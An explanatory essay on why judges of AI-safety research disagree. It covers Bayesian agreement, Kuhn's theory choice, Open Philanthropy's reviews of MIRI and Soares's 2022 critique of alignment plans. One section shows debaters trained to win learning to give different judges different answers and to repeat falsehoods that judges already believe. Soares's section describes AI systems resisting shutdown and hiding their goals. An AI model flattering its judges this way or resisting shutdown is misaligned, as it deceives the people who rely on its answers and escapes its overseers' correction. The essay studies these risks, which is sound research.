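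The more basic problem is the shared prior. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. If that is right, the gap between 80% and 20% must come from different information or from mistakes. Perhaps A has spent years seeing methods keep working on larger models, while B has spent years finding flaws in arguments that looked sound. A debate that brought all of this out could narrow the gap. Aumann concedes that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily about probabilities, which might count against Harsanyi. He doesn't find this conclusive, since each may think the other is systematically biased. But he says that if the priors differ for no further reason, trying to reconcile them makes no sense.

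### Why more evidence may not be enough

Another reason to expect agreement doesn't require a shared prior. In the standard model of learning, people with different priors who see the same long series of informative signals end up agreeing, as long as nobody initially gave the truth zero probability. The judges who share a ratio of 3 are an example. However, the model assumes that everyone knows how likely each signal is under each possible truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, found that even slight doubt about these likelihoods can leave people in substantial disagreement forever.

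In their main example, with percentages added here for illustration, two people watch a very long series of signals to learn which of two states the world is in. The first is almost certain that very nearly 70% of the signals will point to the true state. The second is almost certain that the figure is 72%. Each also allows a tiny probability that the signals are uninformative, in which case any percentage could turn up. Suppose that 70% of the signals point to one state. The first person becomes nearly sure of that state. The second expected 72%, and the sample is too large for the difference to be chance, so this person decides that the signals are uninformative and returns to their prior. If the figure had been 72%, the first person, rather than the second, would have decided that the signals were uninformative.

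At least one of the two judges always fails to learn the truth. Judges who start at 1/3 and 2/3 stay at least a third apart, and the same formula gives a gap of at least 20 points for judges who start at 80% and 20%. Yet at the outset, each judge is almost certain of learning the truth and that the other will not.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some arbitrarily small doubt has this effect in every version of the standard model, but not that every kind of doubt does. In one standard family of cases, the disagreement lasts if the probability people give to possibilities shrinks slowly as those possibilities get more extreme, and disappears if it shrinks fast, as it does under a normal distribution. Beliefs may also come close together for a long time before they separate. A debate over two experiments is far from the infinite series in the theorem, so the result is best taken as a warning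 against assuming that the judges would agree if they had enough data.

In the paper's models, people come to agree on how often each signal will appear in future without necessarily agreeing about the state of the world. Similarly, if A and B both predict that the next experiment will succeed, a bet on it wouldn't reveal their disagreement, and a success would give neither judge a reason to concede.

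The model also allows people to be unsure whether a signal counts for or against a claim. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a university president deciding on a promotion. The candidate's department says that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there would impress the president and five would impress more, but two thousand would make the president start to doubt the department's claim. A judge who heard about two thousand safety tests without a single failure might likewise start to doubt the tests, and B's ratio of 0.8 reflects the same doubt at an earlier stage.

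### The same facts with different weights

So far the judges have disagreed about what the experiments show. They could also agree about every fact and still choose different agendas, because they care about different things.

Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) explains how two judges can reach different verdicts. It lists five criteria that scientists share for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency (both internal and with other accepted theories), broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in producing new findings. Two difficulties prevent these criteria from settling every choice.

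Each criterion is imprecise. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which chemists had hardly tried to do with the older phlogiston theory. But the phlogiston theory, unlike the oxygen theory, could explain why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory had to decide where accuracy mattered more.

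The other difficulty is that the criteria conflict. Ptolemy's astronomy, with a stationary earth at the centre, was consistent with the physics of the time, including its explanations of why stones fall and how water pumps work, while Copernicus's moving earth was not. Copernicus's system was simpler, but only in one sense. It needed one circle per planet, where Ptolemy's needed two, to explain the broad pattern of the planets' movements, but calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work in both systems. An astronomer had to decide how much each consideration should count.

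*Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* (Pirozelli, 2019) expresses this as a weighted sum. Each scientist scores a theory on every criterion, multiplies each score by that criterion's weight, and adds the results. The weights sum to 1. In one example, two scientists agree on both theories' scores on all five criteria but weight the criteria differently. The first theory wins by 0.60 to 0.48 under one set of weights and loses by 0.48 to 0.52 under the other.

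The funder's choice between agendas can work the same way. Suppose that after a long debate both judges agree on scores out of ten for two criteria. "Feedback" is how quickly and clearly researchers find out they are wrong, and "coverage" is how well the results would apply to systems more capable than people.

| | Feedback | Coverage | A's total (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | B's total (weights 0.2 and 0.8) |
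|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical agenda | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Theoretical agenda | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.8 |

Judge A chooses the empirical agenda and Judge B the theoretical one, both by wide margins. With these scores, the choice changes when the weight on feedback passes about 0.42. The debaters could argue about the scores for many turns without changing either verdict. To win B over, the defender of the empirical agenda would have to raise that agenda's coverage score from 3 to more than 6.25.

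In practice, facts and weights are harder to separate. Someone may put more weight on coverage because they expect superhuman systems within three years, and debaters can attack that prediction. A careful judge would ask how much of a weight depends on such predictions. Some of it probably doesn't, since two funders with the same forecasts may still differ on whether they prefer a year of small, checkable gains or a small chance of something that matters far more.

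An agenda also differs from a finished theory because the funder is paying for results that don't exist yet. Pirozelli points out that, in Kuhn's account, scientists also judge what a theory might achieve later, and a few will back one mainly for its promise. Kuhn thought Einstein's rejection of quantum mechanics showed how little current results can matter even to a great scientist. Judges can therefore also differ in how much weight they give to expected results.

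### Does this make the choice irrational?

Many philosophers thought Kuhn had portrayed science as irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, they regarded rule-following as essential to rationality, so a scientist who chose between theories without rules seemed to be choosing without reason. The philosopher Imre Lakatos said that on Kuhn's account theory choice was "a matter of mob psychology".

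Kuhn replied that his critics had misunderstood him. The criteria are good reasons, but they work as values, not as rules that, like a computer program, give everyone the same output from the same input. Values guide what scientists consider but leave part of the decision to them. Kuhn also distinguished judgment from taste. There is little to argue about when someone says they disliked a film, but a scientist who calls a theory too narrow owes colleagues reasons that they can challenge. Judges A and B can both give reasons of that kind for their verdicts.

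Kuhn added that the variation is useful. If every scientist applied the same formula, they would all choose the same theory at the same time, and if it was wrong, nobody would be working on the alternative. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. If nobody had found other reasons to prefer it, Kuhn wrote, astronomers might have forgotten it before anyone made it accurate. Patton similarly argues in *Kuhnian Practical Politics* (2025) that attachment to a paradigm is not always a fault in how someone forms beliefs.

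The philosopher John Norton finds Kuhn's reply evasive. In his notes for a University of Pittsburgh seminar, *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011*, he argues that critics wanted to know whether the criteria lead scientists towards the truth, and that Kuhn answered a different question by pointing out that scientists argue about the criteria. Members of a cult may also have stable values, apply them with difficulty and debate doctrine for decades. Scientific values are better because at least some of them are connected to truth. An inconsistent theory can't be true, for example. Norton thinks Kuhn could easily have made these connections but avoided doing so.

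Norton's objection is serious for an agenda debate. The funder wants safer AI, so a judge's weights are only as good as their ability to pick out research that makes AI safer. People can check that accurate theories have tended to serve physics well, but nobody can check which weights led to aligned superhuman systems, because no such systems have existed. The judges can give reasons for their weights, as Kuhn asked, but they can't yet give the kind of support Norton asks for.

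The judges could try to avoid choosing weights by ranking the agendas on each criterion and deriving an overall ranking from those. The philosopher Samir Okasha used a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that no method of doing this satisfies certain reasonable conditions. In *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, Marcoci and Nguyen answer that this threat to the rationality of science disappears if Kuhn was right about the role of subjective elements in theory choice. Even if their answer succeeds, the verdict still depends partly on the judge.

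Kuhn's defence of variation does little to support a debate with a single judge either. It depends on many scientists making their own choices, so that the community spreads its risk. A single judge produces one verdict, and if that verdict is used to train a model that thousands of researchers consult, they may all receive the same advice.

### What debaters learn from the judges they meet

A developer would train the debaters on many such debates, probably with many judges. Suppose that 80% of the judges resemble A, 20% resemble the B who thinks successful experiments reveal nothing, and the debaters choose their own answers. Every A-type judge decides the claim about stronger models is true, and every B-type judge decides it is false, whatever the debaters say.

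If the debaters don't know who is judging, "true" beats "false" in 80% of debates. To maximize its chance of winning, a debater should therefore answer "true" every time. It should do the same even if only 51% of the judges resemble A. After training, the developer asks the model whether current methods will carry over and gets a confident yes, with no sign that a fifth of the judges disagreed. A second model that learns to stand in for the judges could have the same effect on the training signal if it reports only the more likely verdict, because that would leave out the B-type judges' verdicts entirely.

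If the debaters know who is judging, their best strategy is to say "true" to A-type judges and "false" to B-type ones. The finished model then gives different people different answers to the same factual question. Withholding the judge's name may not prevent this, because a question about embedded agency is a good clue to the judge's type.

When each side in a debate is assigned an answer, the debaters can only learn which arguments work. Suppose the judges are now open to persuasion, and the defender of the claim can lead with one of three arguments. One lists measurements, one gives a theoretical reason why the methods don't depend on a model's ability, and one describes an experiment whose meaning both camps agreed on before anyone ran it. The table gives the defender's chance of winning with each argument if the critic's strategy stays the same.

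| Opening argument | Before an A-type judge | Before a B-type judge | 80% A-type judges | 60% A-type judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 70% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Theory | 30% | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Agreed experiment | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

When the judge's identity is hidden and 80% of the pool is A-type, the defender learns to lead with measurements, even though these rarely persuade B-type judges. When 60% of the pool is A-type, it learns to use the agreed experiment, which is the best argument whenever A-type judges make up between about 17% and 70% of the pool. Hiding the judge's identity can therefore reward arguments that persuade both camps, but only if neither camp is too large. A later section covers how best to combine several judges.

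When the defender can see which type of judge it faces, it presents measurements to A-types and theory to B-types, and wins 68% of debates judged by the 80% pool. It never has a reason to use the agreed experiment, whatever the mix of judges.

Letting the debaters know who is judging can help, though. A defender that knows B doubts the experiments can use its turns to address that doubt, which is the only thing that could change B's mind for a good reason. But it gets the same reward for telling B a falsehood that B already believes, which is the belief-bias problem that Irving and colleagues raised.

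## Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI's theoretical research, 2016–2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, was deciding how much funding to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked mainly on agent foundations since 2013. Open Philanthropy published its reasoning and many of its experts' reviews, and MIRI replied point by point. The reviewers came mostly from computer science and machine learning, so the case shows how outsiders judged the work.

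### Who judged what

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. It also used four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Christiano and Amodei later co-wrote the original debate proposal. Two advisers and one or two external reviewers read each of the four written papers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still unwritten and confidential, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

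The external reviewers and the advisers answered different questions. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reproduces an email that lists them. External reviewers were asked whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether the results improved the understanding of reasoning with limited powers of deduction. Only the advisers were asked whether such results would reduce AI risk. They also rated progress on MIRI's own agenda, whether or not they agreed with it.

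### What logical induction does

Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things a reasoner could in principle work out. For example, nobody has computed the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. Under standard probability theory, the probability that this digit is 7 is either 0 or 1, because the definition of π determines it. But a sensible reasoner without the time to compute the digit would assign a probability of about 1/10.

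*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes such a reasoner as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Traders look for mistakes in the prices, using strategies that a computer can run reasonably fast. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

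Suppose the market sells "this digit is a 7" for 5 cents, for one distant digit of π after another. If about a tenth of those digits turn out to be 7s, a trader who keeps buying gains an average of 5 cents a share without end, so a logical inductor has to raise its price towards 10 cents. Now suppose that a statement and its negation together cost 90 cents. Exactly one of them is true, so anyone who buys both makes 10 cents either way. A logical inductor therefore has to learn statistical patterns and also respect logical relationships.

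*Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm that does both. For any single trader, one can find prices at which it does not trade. The algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has nothing worth buying or selling.

Two of the other papers each dealt with half of this problem. *Inductive Coherence* was about logical relationships, and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* was about patterns in computations whose answers take longer and longer to arrive. Soares wrote that neither was especially compelling alone. MIRI cared about them because the simplest methods for the two tasks turned out to be incompatible, and work on reconciling them led to logical induction. The external reviewers therefore reviewed the two papers without seeing the result that, in MIRI's view, made them worthwhile.

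An important limitation of logical induction is that its criterion restricts profits only in the long run, so a market could set absurd prices for a million days and still satisfy it. One adviser had raised the same objection to *Inductive Coherence*, pointing out that a system could meet its standard while being certain of something it hadn't proved, provided that more computation would eventually correct it. This defect would be serious in a safety guarantee but matters less in a first theory of good reasoning.

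### The verdicts and the first grant

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external reviews and four by advisers.

| Paper | How hard the result was, according to external reviewers | Promise for AI safety, according to advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a proof checker | About 20 people in the world could start such a project at once | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" |
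| *Inductive Coherence* | No estimate from either reviewer | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | One said a day or two for a good graduate student; the other said a couple of weeks for an expert, and longer for a correct write-up | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

The reflection paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns a program that replaces itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. Because of Gödel's theorems, such a program can't simply trust proofs made in its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar showed how to pass trust down through any chosen number of versions, though each version requires a stronger mathematical assumption. The external reviewer called this an important milestone. One adviser thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew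 of, but was "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

Neither external reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* was impressed, and they disagreed about whether earlier research had covered unbounded delays. One found gaps in the main proof and listed earlier work that covered such delays. The other believed no other paper had considered them.

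Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work overall "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the reflection paper a notable exception. According to its summary of the advisers' discussion, the total output resembled one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

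Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. It had strong reservations about the research, but it also doubted its own assessment, because few people were clearly qualified to make one. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the relevant topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem and wanted researchers to try a wider range of approaches. It thought a case could be made for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

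### MIRI's replies

Some of the technical objections had answers that anyone could check. Soares agreed that the *Asymptotic Convergence* proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor supplied the missing steps. When a reviewer asked why the paper hadn't used a simpler standard algorithm, Soares pointed to an example in the paper where that algorithm fails.

In other exchanges, neither side disputed the facts. Reviewers complained that the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* needed exponential time or worse, which makes it useless in practice. Soares replied that earlier theories of ideal reasoning couldn't be computed at all, so an algorithm that finishes, however slowly, was progress. He gave a similar answer to the adviser who expected AI systems to use rules of thumb, arguing that if those rules approximate a method that doesn't work, they probably won't work either.

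Soares guessed that the disagreement over priorities came mostly from MIRI being more pessimistic about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI developers build first. The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* thought MIRI tried very hard to give a system the right set of models of the world, whereas the adviser would assume that developers will get something wrong and make the system robust to the mistake. The adviser still thought it worthwhile for someone to explore MIRI's approach.

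MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the poor reviews should hardly change anyone's mind, like the experiments that Judge B in the previous section expected to succeed either way. But a research group that could always say this would never have to take criticism seriously. The predictions were also only partly right. Soares gave external reviewers an 8% chance of rating *Asymptotic Convergence* as good and a 10% chance for the reflection paper. The reflection paper's reviewer admired it, so at least one outsider could evidently recognise good work of this kind.

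### Dewey's assessment and the second grant

Between the two grants, Dewey (2017) published *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, a personal assessment of MIRI's attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. He accepted much of the argument for this work, including that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he knew of no example of a complete set of axioms helping anyone fix or design a real AI system. He put the chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help at about 20% if researchers did little other alignment work, and at about 10% once he allowed for the alternatives, mainly training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

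Dewey also counted the programme's lack of strong supporters among AI researchers against it. He thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward even though few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social and communication problems. He treated the decision theory differently because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it had convinced him of its quality, and he had no comparable testimony for the rest. He wasn't sure how many supporters among AI researchers would change his mind.

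In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. One reason for the increase was that Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in the area, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. The other was a very positive review of logical induction by a single machine learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers shared that high opinion.

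Open Philanthropy called that review "a significant update", though it said that it wouldn't normally make such a grant to any lab for that reason alone. The review didn't settle the argument about relevance, and Open Philanthropy remained sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions. But it now saw a much more robust case for the narrower claim that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, which can be enough for a funder willing to back long shots.

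Praise from a machine learning researcher was better evidence than praise from MIRI's own circle, because the reviewer had less reason to share that circle's assumptions. How much better depends on how many people Open Philanthropy had consulted, which it did not say. If, for illustration, each qualified researcher independently had a 5% chance of loving a mediocre result, a funder who asked 14 of them would have about an even chance of finding at least one who loved it.

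### Which disagreements followed the camps

The two sides mostly agreed about the mathematics, and the sharpest technical disagreement was between two outsiders. External reviewers and advisers both admired the reflection paper, and Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of the review in which a reviewer said a graduate student could derive *Asymptotic Convergence* in a day or two.

Judgments of relevance divided much more clearly along camp lines. The advisers doubted that MIRI's theorems would apply to future AI, while MIRI's researchers thought such a theory close to indispensable. The division was still imperfect, since one adviser saw "room for legitimate disagreement" and Christiano was relatively optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggested that Christiano might understand the problem better. A commenter on Dewey's post noted that Christiano had pursued MIRI's approach before moving towards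 machine learning, so earlier loyalties could also explain his optimism.

Ratings of how interesting the work was fell in between. One external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* said that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities", but admitted reading the other MIRI papers carelessly. An adviser said the result didn't appeal to their "aesthetic". Although nobody had asked the external reviewers about AI risk, several marked the papers down for having no practical use. A field's standards can evidently affect a rating that is supposed to be purely technical.

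It is hard to measure how much the reviewers' camps affected their judgments. The reviews are anonymous, and the external reviewers may not have belonged to any alignment camp. One of the four advisers did not allow their reviews to be published, and Open Philanthropy did not say which, so the most optimistic adviser's reviews could be missing. No agent foundations specialist from outside MIRI appears among the advisers. Another commenter on Dewey's post pointed out that all four had a machine learning background or favoured that approach, and named a forum where Open Philanthropy could have found others who knew MIRI's work.

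The largest gap is that the advisers did not rate a matching set of prosaic papers. They had to compare MIRI's papers with other safety research, but they relied on general knowledge to do so. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a leading deep learning group. If MIRI's researchers and the advisers had both rated papers from both institutes, their scores could have distinguished a preference for one camp from a generally harsh standard. Studies of grant reviewing in other fields, covered in a later section, come closer to this design.

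### What became of the programme

In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years, through a different committee that saw the basic arguments for and against much as before. Logical induction has kept its reputation among specialists. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. This reputation is good evidence about the quality of the mathematics, but it is little evidence about whether the work helps make AI safe.

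In 2018 MIRI announced new lines of research whose results it would mostly keep private, and in 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems. The advisers had expected MIRI's theory to be least useful in that case, so they could reasonably feel vindicated. But MIRI's leaders did not conclude that the prosaic alternatives were better, as Soares's 2022 verdict on other researchers' plans shows. MIRI's leaders could say that the theory was necessary and that too few people had worked on it early enough.

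## Nate Soares's 2022 verdict on other researchers' plans

Nate Soares, who had answered Open Philanthropy's reviewers on MIRI's behalf in 2016, later judged other researchers' plans himself. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, which he published in July 2022, assesses about 15 approaches to alignment solely by whether they address what he considers the hard part of the problem. Several of the researchers replied in the comments, explaining what they disagreed with.

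### What Soares takes the hard part to be

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem*, published a month earlier, explains the premise behind this standard. He expects that an AI system will at some point begin to do very well in areas far outside its training, mastering subjects such as physics and bioengineering, but that its good behaviour will not carry over to those areas. He calls this change the "sharp left turn". It need not involve a system rewriting its own code. Soares compares it to the general intelligence that people have and chimpanzees lack.

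His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but it worked through hunger and sexual desire because the apes couldn't reason about reproduction. When humans became able to understand what selection had favoured, they did not adopt leaving more descendants as their goal, and they invented contraception.

Soares also gives a reason to expect the same of AI. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, because accurate thinking helps with almost any task. Nothing comparable pushes a system's goals towards those its developers intended. A system can usually achieve more of its goals if it keeps running, so better reasoning would tend to undo any training to accept being switched off.

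Soares imagines a company that trains a system in video games to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company decides that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities extend far beyond the games, and it starts trying to avoid shutdown.

Like the version of Judge B who thought the experiments would succeed either way, someone who believes this story won't be reassured when current models behave well. Soares admitted that this is inconvenient, because sceptics may remain sceptical until it is too late. He said a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn could too, though he couldn't say in advance which thresholds.

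### Four of the verdicts

Soares asked whether each plan would help with this problem if it succeeded on its own terms. He treated its chance of success separately, so a plan could pass even if he expected it to fail. He wanted many independent attempts, and wrote that a hundred fairly unrelated agendas of this kind might put the odds in humanity's favour. If each had a 1% chance of working, for example, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would work. He found roughly four, which would reduce that chance to 4%.

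| Plan, as Soares understood it | Verdict | Premise behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI: train AI systems to be truthful, then ask them whether they are plotting anything | Misses the problem | Truthfulness learned in training won't survive the sharp left turn by default |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK): train a second system to report what the first one knows, and correct bad behaviour early | Assumes the problem away | New abilities may not come from training, and the second system may stop understanding the first |
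| Careful training: keep training systems while watching for unintended goals | Doesn't engage with the problem | Abilities will generalise much further than goals |
| Natural abstractions (theoretical): find mathematical facts about concepts that could be used to understand any AI's thinking | Addresses the problem, but probably won't succeed | A method based on such facts could still work after the sharp left turn |

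Soares objected that Truthful AI presupposed a way to make a very capable system reliably pursue a chosen goal. He thinks nobody knows how to do this even for a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, whereas truthfulness depends on what the system's operators believe and on what counts as misleading them. A plan to make such a system truthful therefore has to solve the diamond problem and also specify a more complicated goal.

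Soares's worry about ELK was that an AI system might gain new abilities outside gradient descent, the training process that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers in small steps to improve its performance. Most of what people can do that their distant ancestors couldn't comes from culture and textbooks, not from changes in their genes. If an AI system gains abilities in a similar way, developers may have no training step at which to correct it. The system might also develop concepts that the second system can't interpret, much as someone who had learned to read an ape's visual system would still be unable to follow a mathematician's thoughts.

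Soares doubted the hypothesis behind alignment researcher John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. He welcomed the work anyway, because identifying a system's concepts even after its way of thinking has changed would be a first step towards controlling its goals. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger asked why he didn't give the same credit to Eric Drexler's proposal to use many narrow AI services, which could communicate in a deliberately limited language. Soares answered that Wentworth was trying to solve the problem, whereas Drexler was looking for a way around it. He was glad that some people were doing this, but he didn't count it as work on the problem itself.

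### What the researchers replied

Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the researchers behind Truthful AI, disputed the summary. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he said that the project had never been an attempt at the hard part. He hoped that norms of truthfulness would help society deal with hard challenges, and that the topic would attract talented people who weren't yet thinking about alignment. He wrote that Soares could criticise him for choosing other work, but that he would not accept "the charge of missing the point".

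Cotton-Barratt also disagreed with part of the standard. He wanted more people to aim at the central problems, but not everyone, because researchers might not yet understand those problems well enough to make progress. He didn't see the hard part clearly himself and thought a premature attempt might be wasted. As for the premise, he wanted to know more about what a sharp left turn would be and whether one would happen.

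Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center (ARC) developed ELK, disputed both the premise and Soares's kind of argument for it. ARC's researchers write down specific ways a system's abilities might extend beyond its training, such as long chains of logical deduction or trial and error in new surroundings, and then check whether a proposed method would still work. Christiano considered several sources of ability other than gradient descent, including systems that search for good plans internally or invent new algorithms. Some raised real difficulties, but none looked fatal to his approach. He thought the "sharp left turn" was too vague to check in this way, and that the vagueness hid serious holes in the argument.

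Wentworth objected that stating a problem precisely can be the hardest part of solving it. He compared Christiano's position to refusing to form an opinion on an updated covid vaccine until a large clinical trial reports. Christiano answered that he was asking for concrete examples rather than a formal statement, and that a real pattern should show up in particular cases. He said existing strategies failed for more basic reasons, so he knew of none whose only problem was the sharp left turn. Both men were doing theoretical work, so even theorists can disagree about what counts as evidence of a problem.

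Another ELK researcher disputed the summary. The researcher said that developers wouldn't rely on ELK to ask an AI system whether it was being deceptive, because the system might not know, and that the method wasn't meant to deal with a sharp left turn.

Soares wrote one dialogue to represent both Rohin Shah's and Richard Ngo's views on careful training. Shah mostly accepted the summary, though he described his plan as strengthening oversight as much as possible so that it can detect problems in a system's reasoning as well as its results. He agreed that his approach would probably help little if a sharp left turn happened, but he thought one was unlikely and was working on the futures he expected. He and Soares could therefore judge the same debate differently, like Judges A and B.

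Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. A judge who agreed with Ngo would expect a plan that works only if there is no sharp left turn to still be useful in about 80% of possible futures. Soares's test is about the other 20%.

Wentworth accepted Soares's premise and standard, but corrected the summary of his work in his own favour. Soares had written that Wentworth now spent most of his time describing human values. Wentworth replied that he was mostly studying how minds represent concepts, and looking for claims he could test on existing systems and prove for new ones.

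People whose plans Soares had not assessed also argued over the premise. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thought evolution was the wrong comparison. Evolution shaped how people learn and what they find rewarding, and individuals then acquired values from their own experiences. Pope thought training an AI system looks more like that individual learning than like evolution. He argued that someone who loves dogs probably wouldn't get rid of them after becoming much more powerful. A reader answered that people also behave differently when their surroundings change, and may hide what they want until they have the power to leave a hostile environment. Shah objected that natural selection involved no effort to give people the right goals, whereas AI developers can look for wrong goals and train against them.

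Some of the disputes over summaries came from how Soares wrote the piece. Most of his dialogues were with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. He had shown the text to only a few of the researchers, because waiting for replies delayed publication. One commenter said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of paraphrases instead of quotations. Soares did quote Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman directly, at their request, but Armstrong still complained that Soares had concentrated on a minor feature of their method.

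### Did the verdicts follow the judge's camp?

Soares thought about three MIRI-supported approaches addressed some of the hard part of alignment, as did natural abstractions and perhaps a very ambitious form of interpretability. He thought two more might make AI slightly safer if somebody else solved the main problem. In his view, at least nine others assumed the problem away or relied on the hope of avoiding it. The first group included every MIRI-supported approach on the list but only a minority of the others.

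Soares explained this apparent favouritism by saying that MIRI funded, or offered to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thought would help with this problem, so his standard had partly determined which researchers MIRI supported. That answers the charge that he passed work because it was MIRI's, but the result still isn't independent of his camp, because the same premise shaped both the funding and the verdicts.

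Soares did criticise work close to MIRI's own. At the past decade's rate, he expected research like that of Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, whom MIRI supported, to take about a century to produce enough understanding. He also wrote that he had spent a few years on the problem himself and failed. But he criticised only the speed and scale of this work, not its aim. He said he would be especially brief about MIRI's researchers, and he wrote no sceptical dialogue for them, so the work closest to his own got the least scrutiny.

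ELK, a theoretical agenda, failed Soares's test, while he strongly endorsed putting more effort into interpretability, which is largely experimental, so his verdicts don't simply reward theory over experiments. He thought interpretability would solve the hard part only if researchers came to understand an advanced system well enough to redirect its goals, and most of them were aiming much lower. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since moved further from that ambition, so their newer work would probably get less credit by Soares's standard, however useful it is now.

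Dropping the premise would change some of Soares's verdicts much more than others. The case against careful training would largely disappear, as Shah's reply suggests. So would both of Soares's main objections to ELK, though he had set aside whether the method was practical. Truthful AI would still need a way to make systems truthful, but good test results would be better evidence that the method had worked. Natural abstractions would still have some value but would lose its main advantage over other plans.

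At least one of Soares's verdicts hardly depended on his premise of a sharp left turn. He attributed to Andrew Critch a plan to get AI companies and governments to cooperate on safety. He objected that the companies had missed their chance in about 2015 and that officials couldn't tell good technical solutions from bad ones. Those are judgments about politics, so someone who considered a sharp left turn impossible could share them.

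### Ngo's attempt at a more neutral standard

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Ngo tried to define the field by features of the research itself. He thought it was a mistake to classify work by its effects, which are hard to predict. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more obedient but also more capable. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they expect different dangers.

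Ngo proposed two criteria. One is to focus on the worst things a system might do, including rare misbehaviour when it expects nobody to notice, rather than on its average performance. The other is to try to understand the thinking that produces a system's behaviour. He borrowed this distinction between thought and behaviour from psychology, where behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner studied only what people and animals did. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that learned responses couldn't explain how people produce and understand endless new sentences, and psychologists eventually began to study thought as well as behaviour.

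The two criteria form a grid, which Ngo filled with typical examples.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Building larger models | Training on human ratings | Resisting inputs designed to cause errors |
| Science of behaviour | Study of training algorithms | Scalable oversight | AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned system can do) |
| Science of cognition | Interpretability based on concepts | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

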